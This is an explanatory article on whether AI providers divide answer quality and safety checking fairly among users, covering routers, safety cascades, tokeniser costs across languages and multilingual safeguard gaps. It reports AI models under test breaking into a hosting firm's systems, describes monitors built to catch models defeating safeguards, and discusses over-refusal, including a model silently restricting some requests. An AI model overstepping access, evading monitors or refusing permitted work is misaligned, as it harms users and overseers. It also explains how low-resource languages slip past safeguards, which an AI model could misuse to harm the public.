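# Fairness of Unequal Safety and Answer Quality Across AI Users and Requests

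## How providers divide computing effort among requests

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text and answers questions by producing new text one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models as online services. Training a model takes a great deal of computing, and so does using it, because every answer occupies specialised chips in a data centre while the model writes. *Inference compute* is the computing spent on answering a request rather than on training the model.

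Providers spend more inference compute on some requests than on others. A large model does more arithmetic per word than a small one, and a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can take many steps or few. *Safety compute* is the part of inference compute used to check whether the request or the reply is safe, and this work does not appear in the answer. A *tier* is a level of service, which either the user's plan or the provider's software can set. So two people who type the same words can receive different amounts of effort and checking. Whether either has grounds for complaint depends on the reason for the difference and on the answers they received.

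### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, why the bacterial culture for a biology project keeps dying. The service can put less computing effort into this question than into another by using a smaller model, reasoning more briefly, making fewer attempts at an answer, or running a lighter safety check.

Providers first divide computing effort by subscription plan, which determines the models a person can use. As of early December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free accounts get a Luna model, from the fastest and cheapest line, while subscribers can use the stronger Sol and, on more expensive plans, Astra. Plans also limit use of the more expensive models. When subscribers on the $200 plan reach the weekly limit for the top model, ChatGPT automatically switches them to an older model with a medium amount of reasoning,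 so the same person can get different tiers of service within a week.

Within the plan, a program called a *router* can pick the model and the amount of reasoning for each request. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys how routers estimate a request's difficulty. The crudest use the length of the text, its rare words or its sentence structure. Others use a small trained model or have a language model grade the difficulty. RouteLLM, one of the systems in the survey, was trained on people's votes between pairs of answers. For each request *q*, it estimates the probability *p(q)* that an expensive model would give a better answer than a cheap one. The operator sets a threshold *t*, and the request goes to the expensive model only if *p(q)* is at least *t*. Raising *t* saves money by moving the requests that were just above the old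 threshold to the cheap model. A router can also misjudge a request, since a short question in plain words can be very hard.

A *cascade* is a chain in which a model or check that uses little computing acts first and passes only some requests to one that uses more. When a cascade is used to produce answers, a small model replies first, and a larger model takes over only if the reply's estimated quality is too low. Systems can also vary the number of attempts. BEST-Route, another system that Moslem and Kelleher describe, can have a small model write several answers to the same request and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. For harder requests, it generates more answers or uses a larger model. A request that gets one attempt has fewer chances of a good answer than one that gets five.

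More computing effort does not always improve answers. Moslem and Kelleher cite research showing that models often "overthink" simple requests and "underthink" complex ones, and other work showing that written-out reasoning improved answers mainly in mathematics and logic.

ChatGPT has mostly moved away from automatic routing between quick answers and longer reasoning. In August 2025, GPT-5 users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and OpenAI expected most of them to want the automatic option, according to a copy of its release note on time.graphics. OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for the Free and Go plans that December, according to a note reproduced by devicebase. It did the same for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), although the service can still switch models for safety, as it might when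 a user is in acute distress. Business customers keep the older arrangement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting that automatically adds reasoning when the user has selected the quick mode, which may use up the reasoning allowance.

Most individual users now choose the reasoning effort themselves, a choice the router used to make for them. A student on a free account gets a quick answer unless they know to select "Think". This may suit people who understand the menu, but it probably does less for those who have never opened it.

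### The two-stage safety review

The student's question also goes through a safety check, where the cascade is still automatic. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes OpenAI's design. For sensitive domains such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) first determines whether the content falls within the domain. OpenAI tunes this classifier for high recall, so it should catch nearly everything relevant, but it also flags a good deal of harmless content. A slower model, the Safety Reasoner, then reviews the flagged content. It reasons about how a written safety policy applies and classifies the main model's output using a detailed list of harm categories. This classification determines how the service responds.

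The first stage would probably flag a question about growing bacteria, and the second would ideally identify it as part of a school project. A request for a birthday poem passes the first stage and doesn't go to the second.

OpenAI does not run the slow model on everything because it takes too much time and computing. The saving from a cascade is easy to work out. Let *c₁* be the cost of the quick screen, *c₂* the cost of the slow review, and *f* the share of content that the screen flags. The average cost per request is

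*c₁ + f × c₂*.

If the slow review costs a hundred times as much as the screen and the screen flags 2% of requests, the average comes to three times the cost of the screen. Reviewing everything with the slow model would cost a hundred times as much as the screen. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

A cascade saves computing effort by sending the slow reviewing model only what the quick screening model flags, so harmful content that the screen misses is never reviewed. If the screen catches a share *r₁* of harmful content and the reviewer recognises a share *r₂* of what reaches it, the two together catch *r₁ × r₂*. With 95% and 90%, that is about 86%. If the screen catches only 70% on some kind of request, the combined figure falls to 63%, even though the reviewer is as accurate as before. A cascade can therefore protect one set of requests less well without anyone having decided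 to review them less carefully, because less of their harmful content reaches the reviewer.

It is unclear how much the extra computing improves accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its safety models gives results from an internal test in which a model had to label each item correctly under several policies at once. The Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of items, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Of the two models that OpenAI released publicly, the larger, with roughly 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 46.3%, and the smaller, with roughly 20 billion, reached 43.6%. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, the smaller model scored slightly higher than the larger. OpenAI also acknowledges that a conventional classifier, which uses less computing, can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy if it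 is trained on tens of thousands of good examples.

OpenAI's current models still use the two stages, with some changes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, the first stage scans messages in all conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content, partly using patterns in the model's internal activity. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors that activity while the model writes. If it detects possible harm, the user sees no new text until a separate check finishes. A user whose harmless request looks suspicious therefore waits longer, even if the answer is then shown in full.

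The depth of checking also varies by model. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 family describes safeguards matched to the capabilities of each of its three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. A request that goes to a cheaper model may get lighter checks, but this need not leave anyone less safe, because a weaker model can also do less damage. Checking also depends on an account's history. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk in cybersecurity, Astra refuses more and monitoring uses more context.

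### Why providers ration effort

Cost is the most obvious reason providers ration computing effort. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that between August and December 2025 OpenAI spent $4 billion running the models behind its products (inference compute), or two thirds of its $6 billion revenue, before any other costs. A provider with such margins could not afford to give the longest reasoning and fullest review to every simple request, such as a birthday poem.

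Waiting time is another reason to limit reasoning and safety checks. Reasoning takes seconds or minutes, and a check that must finish before the answer appears adds to the delay. OpenAI sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner asynchronously, meaning alongside the conversation, so that the user gets the reply at once and the company can still step in afterwards. However, the user may see harmful text before the review is over.

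Hardware also limits providers, because none can buy unlimited amounts of it at short notice. In the August 2025 release note, OpenAI restricted one large model, GPT-4.5, to its Pro subscribers "due to GPUs", the chips that run these models. Safety checks use the same supply of chips, which leaves fewer for answering users' questions. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath in August 2026 that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

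### What OpenAI has disclosed about safety compute

OpenAI has published two similar-looking figures for how much computing its checks use. They measure different things, so the second is not an update of the first.

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that in some recent launches the fraction of total compute devoted to safety reasoning had "ranged as high as 16%". This is a peak for those launches, and OpenAI gave neither an average nor a definition of "total compute". The figure appears in a passage on the Safety Reasoner, so it probably leaves out the small classifiers and any thinking about safety that the main model does itself. OpenAI also said that it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so the share may well be lower once a product has been out for some months.

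The second figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which puts the overhead of a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The paper adds that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The system followed an incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts code and models. Its purpose is to catch a model misbehaving by gaining unauthorised access, stealing data, destroying things or defeating safeguards. It too is a cascade, in which classifiers read the model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to increasingly compute-intensive automated investigators, which can alert staff.

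At that date the system covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at the level of Sol or above used tools, for example to run code. It also covered all use of Astra, then unreleased, with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the 20% reflected internal research and that customers would not bear the cost. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute falls under the monitoring. The 20% therefore does not measure how much checking an ordinary ChatGPT request receives.

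The two percentages also have different bases. An overhead of 20% means 20 units of checking added to every 100 units of monitored work, which is just under 17% of the combined 120. This figure seems to be close to 16% only by coincidence.

In September 2026, with the release of Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of that model with tools. The company said this came at "significant compute cost" but gave no percentage. Coverage depends on how the customer connects. The system does not cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for software developers, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Some requests through another interface, the Responses API, arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The system can raise an alert about these requests but cannot pause the conversation automatically.

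OpenAI did not break either figure down by plan, language or type of user, so neither shows who receives more checking and who receives less. Even a complete breakdown would describe only computing effort, and unequal effort is not necessarily unfair. A question about the capital of Peru needs less work than a question about whether two medicines are safe together, and the person who asked about Peru loses nothing by getting the small model. Fairness depends mainly on whether less computing leaves someone with a worse answer or weaker protection, and whether that person could fairly object to the loss.

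## Equal compute, equal answers and equal protection

Anyone who complains of getting less has to specify what they are getting less of. In the 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", the economist Amartya Sen criticised the usual answers to what a society should equalise. Equal incomes leave a disabled person able to do less than others, because they have to spend some of the money on a wheelchair and still can't reach some places. If only happiness counted, a disabled person who was as happy as others because of a sunny temperament would be owed no extra help. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do, such as move about, feed themselves and take part in the life of their community, and called these abilities *capabilities*.

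The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended equality of resources in two 1981 articles. He objected that equalising satisfaction would give more resources to people who had cultivated a taste for champagne than to people content with beer. He instead measured a person's share by how much the resources in it matter to others. In his example, shipwrecked people bid for an island's goods with equal numbers of clamshells, and the division is fair if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. He added compensation for disabilities, based on the insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that compensation should depend on whether people could have avoided a disadvantage. In his view, even an expensive taste gives someone a claim to compensation if they cannot help having it.

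Compute is a resource, an answer is one of its results, and a capability is what the answer lets someone do, such as give a child the right dose of medicine. Two users have *equal compute* if the provider spends the same inference compute on each. They have *equal answers* if the replies serve each user's purposes equally well, and *equal protection* if the system is equally likely to keep each user from harm. Any one of these can hold while the other two fail, as three invented cases show.

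Two parents ask how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. The provider uses the same model for both and limits each reply to 300 *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The parent who writes in English gets the dose and a warning about overdose. The parent who writes in Odia, an Indian language that can need five times as many tokens as English, gets a reply that breaks off before the warning. Both parents get equal compute, but the second gets a less complete answer and less protection against an overdose.

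Two people ask whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets. A small model answers the first with no further check, while a reasoning model answers the second and a separate model reviews the reply. Both get the same correct advice, but the first person has less protection because nothing would have caught a mistake.

Finally, a system can protect users equally but give them unequal compute and answers. Suppose one student asks for a birthday poem and another asks about bacterial toxins. The system is equally likely to keep either student from harm, but it spends far more compute on the toxin question and then answers it vaguely as a precaution.

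### Sharing a busy server

Engineers who run shared computers have mostly settled on giving each user an equal share of resources. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea to chat services. Many systems handle requests in order of arrival, so one client who sends thousands can slow down everyone else. The common remedy is to limit each client's requests per minute, but the limit applies even when chips are idle. It also counts a request of 2,000 tokens the same as one of 200.

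Sheng and colleagues instead measure service in weighted tokens. If a client has had *n_p* input tokens read and *n_q* output tokens written, the service received is

*W = w_p × n_p + w_q × n_q*.

The weights *w_p* and *w_q* reflect the computing resources used for input and output tokens. Output usually has the higher weight because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

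The Virtual Token Counter scheduler keeps a running total of each client's token use. When the server has room, it takes the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest total. It counts input tokens immediately and output tokens as the model writes them, since nobody knows beforehand how long an answer will be. If an input token counts as one unit and an output token as two, a request with 1,000 tokens each way adds 3,000 units to the client's total, and one with 100 each way adds 300. If one client sends only the long requests and another only the short ones, and both always have requests waiting, the second client gets about ten answered for every one of the first client's.

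Clients cannot save up unused service. When a client returns after a period without requests, the scheduler raises its total to at least the lowest total among the clients already waiting. Otherwise a client who had been away for a week could take over the server until the totals evened out.

Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unequal the service can become. For any two clients who both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference in *W* is at most

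*2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M)*,

where *L* is the longest permitted input and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the batch being processed. With room for 10,000 tokens, as in one of their test set-ups, and the weights above, the gap can't exceed 40,000 units, whether the period is a minute or a day. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee a gap smaller than *w_q × M* if it keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request. Their method is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible.

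This is close to Dworkin's idea of a fair share, since each client's total reflects how much of the server they have taken from others. The scheduler does not factor in what the tokens are for. It also equalises service between clients rather than people, so a school with 500 pupils on one account could get the same share as one programmer. A weighted version lets the operator give some clients a larger share, which suits a company with paid tiers. A client with weight two gets twice the service of a client with weight one.

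### What a token buys in different languages

A *tokeniser* cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. Its vocabulary usually comes from mostly English text, so a common English word may be one token while a word in a rarer script is split into single letters or parts of letters. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues showed that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and Ahia and colleagues linked higher token counts to higher prices and less useful models.

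Newer tokenisers have narrowed many of these gaps. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. The table gives some of their token-count ratios to English. OpenAI introduced the newer of its two tokenisers with GPT-4o and kept it for the GPT-5 family. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for the country's languages. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how many sentences of average length fit into 10,000 tokens with the GPT-4o tokeniser.

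| Language | GPT-4 tokeniser | GPT-4o tokeniser | Sarvam-30B tokeniser | Sentences in 10,000 tokens (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 383 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 244 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 211 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 77 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 | 28 |

If the Virtual Token Counter gave an English-speaking and an Odia-speaking client 10,000 tokens each, it would count them as equally served, although the English speaker had received five times as much text. The difference also affects prices. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical customer-support service that handles 100,000 chats on GPT-4o would cost about 56,640 rupees a month in English and 283,601 in Odia.

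The problem extends beyond India and unfamiliar scripts. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, found that French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven tokenisers in current use. Khmer needed 2.4 times as many as English with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 times as many with Tekken, the tokeniser of the French company Mistral. For languages in the Ethiopic script, *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives a ratio to English of 7.36 on the GPT-4o tokeniser and 2.47 on that of Gemma 4. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba had the highest ratio of the languages tested on GPT-4o's tokeniser, even though it is written in Latin letters.

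Long conversations can widen the gap in cost. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a task in which the software resends the whole conversation at every turn. The French version passed 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. Models also limit the number of tokens in a conversation, so a French speaker reaches that limit sooner.

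Token counts are only comparable within one system. Anthropic's current tokeniser splits all text into smaller pieces than the others do, and it used 84,000 tokens for an English collection that took the others 52,000 to 54,000. Prices per token also vary widely. In the support service example, GPT-4o cost 16 times as much in English as Sarvam's larger model. Token counts also don't measure answer quality.

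An Odia speaker could still object to receiving the same number of tokens as an English speaker. Hardly anyone chooses their first language, so this looks like the kind of disadvantage that Cohen thought gave people a claim. It also isn't much like Dworkin's example of a taste for champagne, because Odia doesn't inherently require far more tokens. Sarvam's tokeniser uses only 43% more for it than for English. A bilingual speaker could switch to English, but they may describe a sick child's symptoms much less well in a second language.

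Removing the gap completely would put others at a disadvantage. Serval trained small tokenisers on different mixtures of French and English. Raising the French share of the text from zero to a quarter cut the French ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it from a quarter to three quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens and added 3.8% to the English count. The first increase therefore brought most of the benefit with little disadvantage to others, which makes the case for it much stronger than the case for exact parity.

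An operator could also correct for language in the scheduler by counting each Odia token as a fifth of an English one, since Sheng and colleagues allow for other measures of usage. The two clients would then get about the same amount of text, but the Odia speaker would use five times the compute, and on a busy server other people would wait longer. The operator can't give both clients equal compute and equal amounts of text until someone improves the tokeniser.

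### Faster answers for some languages than others

Even when two users get answers from the same model, one may wait longer. In *speculative decoding*, a small model called the drafter guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model accepts guesses that agree well enough with its own probabilities and replaces the first one it rejects. Any given text is then as likely to be produced as if the large model had written it alone, so quality does not suffer. The time saved depends on how many guesses the large model accepts.

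Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, use this formula for the expected speed-up:

*(1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α) × (γc + 1))*.

Here *α* is the share of guesses accepted, *γ* is the number of guesses per round, and *c* is the time the drafter takes for one step compared with the large model. With four guesses and a drafter that takes a tenth of the time, an acceptance rate of 80% makes answers about 2.4 times as fast. At 70% they are about 2.0 times as fast. (These settings are only an illustration.)

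Sandler and colleagues tested two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems in several languages. Acceptance rates differed by 13% between the fastest language and the slowest, Japanese, which also had the lowest accuracy. Their analysis suggests that the drafter is the main cause. Where the large model handles a language well, acceptance depends mostly on how well the drafter has learned that language. The gap may be quite different in commercial services, which use other models.

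A Japanese speaker in this test waits longer than an English speaker, but still less than without speculative decoding, so the complaint can only be about how the benefit is shared. Equal compute would not settle it, because the slower answer already uses more compute. When the large model rejects more guesses, it needs more rounds of work to produce the same length of text.

Sandler and colleagues retrained the drafter, giving most weight to the languages where it matched the large model worst, and left the large model unchanged. Simply minimising the gap might slow down the fastest language, so they removed the part of the calculation that rewarded this. Their measure of unfairness improved by 12% on average.

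### Good answers from a cheaper model

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, a quick model then available to free users, did about as well as the company's slower reasoning models on its hardest health tests. These tests use realistic conversations, which OpenAI scores against criteria written by doctors. GPT-5.5 Instant also did substantially better than the quick model released two months earlier, which OpenAI credited to advances in the models and its work with physicians. Users therefore got better answers without moving to a model that reasons longer.

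A separate study compared GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to health questions with replies written by doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Another panel of doctors rated the model's replies higher. The study covered 3,500 reviewed responses.

A free user with an ordinary health question in June would have had little reason to object to the quick model. Even when averages are similar, answer quality can still differ on rare emergencies or in particular languages, where a worse answer might do the most harm. Free accounts have since moved to a Luna model, so the June result doesn't show how good their answers are now.

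### Whom a safeguard protects

It matters whom a safeguard protects. A *user-protecting safeguard* mainly benefits the person making the request, as when ChatGPT switches models because someone seems to be in acute distress. A *public-protecting safeguard*, such as a check for questions about biological weapons, mainly benefits people whom the user might harm. Some safeguards do both. An AI agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page may protect the user's files and the people in their address book.

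If a self-harm check works badly for speakers of one language, those speakers bear most of the risk. A bioweapons check that works badly for them endangers the whole public and doesn't especially disadvantage those speakers, who may even have fewer harmless questions blocked.

*Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request or watering down the answer, and it is one of the drawbacks of a safeguard. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 biology questions come from people planning serious harm. A check that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will stop nine dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. That may well be justified if one of the nine could have led to an epidemic, but probably not if the worst outcome was a failed school experiment. Harmless users may at least benefit from a safeguard meant to protect them, whereas one meant to protect the public leaves them refused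 or given weaker answers mainly for the safety of others.

Anthropic knowingly accepted unequal answer quality when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, in June 2026. When a safety classifier flagged a request, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line answered instead. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affected people with biology questions far more than that average suggests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked Fable from answering almost all biology questions at launch, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The decision let programmers and financial analysts use Fable sooner, but people with biology questions got weaker answers.

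In August Anthropic reduced these biology switches by about 85% in its tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research. In September the company reported about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool.

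Users can only count over-refusals they can see. Fable 5 at first restricted some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company later made the restriction visible and apologised.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, both at a standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable is open to paying subscribers and developers, while Mythos is for security and life-science users whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most of the company's apps, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

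The vetted user has fewer safeguards and gets better answers, though how much better depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a small gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The loss on an individual flagged request can be much larger. Opus 5, which takes over biology requests, scored 29.0% on the same test in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The test covers science in general, so this is only a rough guide to what a biologist loses.

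Vetted users seem to give up little of their own protection. The safeguards that Anthropic relaxes for them mainly protect the public. Its life-sciences programme adjusts the rules for professional research and leaves all other safeguards in place. Its *Cyber Verification Program* still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level of access. A security tester might lose a check that would have prevented an accident on their own systems, but they are also better able to find the weaknesses an attacker would use.

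To protect the public, Anthropic relies heavily on blocking requests from unvetted users. For vetted users, it relies more on identity checks, security requirements and, for the more dangerous work, limits on the number of people with access. People outside the programme could suffer if a criminal stole a vetted account, but they could also benefit if the programme helps defenders repair software sooner.

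A harmless user who cannot pass the vetting therefore has a stronger complaint than a vetted user who gets fewer safeguards. People on Anthropic's free plan cannot apply to the cybersecurity programme. Individuals on paid plans can apply only for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, requires the next level, and Anthropic gives that only to organisations. A company's records are probably easier to check than one person's intentions. But an honest tester who works alone still gets a weaker model for some of the same work because other people might misuse the stronger one.

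## Weaker safeguards in some languages

A safeguard can work less well in one language than in another, even when a provider runs the same model and checks for everyone. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests largely through examples, most of them in English. This training often carries over poorly to *low-resource languages*, which have little text available for training and testing models, such as Somali or Khmer.

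Researchers usually measure how safeguards differ between languages by sending a model the same requests in each language and comparing the replies. Most of these tests use harmful requests, so they mainly cover safeguards that protect the public. Speakers of a language bear more of the risk themselves when other safeguards fail, for example when a model agrees with their mistaken belief about a drug or a filter lets through abuse aimed at them.

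### Government tests in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that government AI safety bodies published in January 2026. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two *open-weight* models (models that anyone can download and run), Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

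The teams started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get a model to ignore its instructions. They produced over 6,000 new translations, though a few languages got only part of the set. Another language model graded every reply, then people who knew the language graded it too, and the human grade counted when the two disagreed. An acceptable reply had to be relevant as well as safe.

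On average, 85.1% of replies from one model and 73.7% from the other were acceptable. The teams did not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Even Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text, had worse results than English.

Safety varied more between kinds of harm than the averages suggest. When prompts tried to override the model's instructions, at least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, so a Swahili speaker's protection depended heavily on which model they used.

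The human graders disagreed with the grading model on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Most often, the grading model had accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Providers also use language models to review replies in live services, and a reviewer with the same weakness would let such replies through.

The 10 to 15% figure is only a rough guide because the teams analysed one run per language, had few human graders for most languages and used translated prompts, some of which made little sense in another culture. Both models date from 2024.

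Other tests have found much larger gaps. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four small open-weight models refused 83% to 100% of prompts in English. In Somali, Gemma-2-9B refused 60%, Qwen-2.5-7B 25%, Llama-3.1-8B 7% and Aya-23-8B 5%. Far less training text exists in Somali than in most of the languages in the government exercise, and the models were smaller. The measure also differs, because a garbled reply does not count as a refusal.

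Results for the newest commercial models look much better, but they give little information about individual languages. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without added instructions, 94.67% of its replies to harmful requests gave no harmful help. In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. Neither test included the extra classifiers that run in the live service.

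Anthropic's safety document gives these rates for all seven languages combined. If each language had the same number of prompts, the overall rate of 99.53% could mean 100% in six languages and 96.7% in the seventh. The lower rate of 94.67% could mean 100% in six languages and about 63% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that the gaps are this large, but the published averages don't rule them out. The test also included no language as poorly resourced as Somali.

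### Separating the language from the prompt and the model

A model's failure rate in one language can combine the effects of weak safeguards in every language, unusually tricky prompts and bad translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with *item response theory*, which examiners use to tell whether a wrong answer is due to a weak pupil or a hard question.

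They took 315 prompts from MultiJail, a public collection in ten languages, and sent each version ten times to 61 model configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. This produced 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded them as safe or unsafe, and two human graders who checked a sample of 300 agreed with it on 93% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues then fitted this formula for the probability of a safe reply:

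*P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*.

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In the first inner bracket, *θ* is the model's general safety and *δ* is how much safer or less safe it is in the prompt's language. In the second, *β* is how hard the prompt is in English, *γ* is how much harder the language makes prompts in general, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language. The multiplier *α* reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero.

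Suppose that *α* is 1, *θ* is 2 and *β* is 0. The model then replies safely in English 88% of the time. If the same prompt in Swahili has a *γ* of 0.5 and a *τ* of 1, with *δ* still zero, the probability falls to 62%. (These values are invented.)

The formula alone cannot determine whether Swahili is hard in general or each Swahili prompt happens to be hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of *τ* were small unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

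English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, and for 22 of 53 on a second collection of prompts. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali, and found that it had in only 2.2% of the replies they examined.

This result is less general than it sounds because the 61 configurations come from 16 underlying models, most run at several randomness settings, and 16 of the 22 configurations are versions of Grok. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. Nobody has yet explained the reversal, though some developers may have emphasized helpfulness more in English.

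Some prompts were also harder in one language even after accounting for the model and the language's overall difficulty. With that adjustment, 44% of the prompts outside the fixed set were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were often in prompts about physical matters such as theft and weapons, and less often in prompts about abstract ones such as discrimination.

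Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although it had a large effect on a few prompts. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so answering it was not a safety failure. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme *τ* values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as American slurs or institutions that mean little elsewhere. Most of the variation in *τ* remains unexplained.

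Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on the next. A test that runs each prompt only once, like the government exercise, can therefore be especially misleading in these languages, where people already know the least about the safeguards.

### Recognising harm without refusing

When a model answers a dangerous request in Sinhala, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same either way. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked inside three open-weight models to tell the two cases apart.

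They first measured refusals in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large collection of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones, while Gemma-2-9B's fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave them a direction from harmless to harmful in the model's internal activity. They could then score any new prompt by how far it lay along this direction.

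The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model normally refused.

Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 10, and harmful English prompts average 14 while harmless ones average 4. If the averages in Sinhala are 8 and 2, the score still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model answers most of the harmful ones. Lowering the limit to 5 for Sinhala would make the model refuse most of them. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the harmful direction inside the models, refusals in low-resource languages rose, which supports this explanation.

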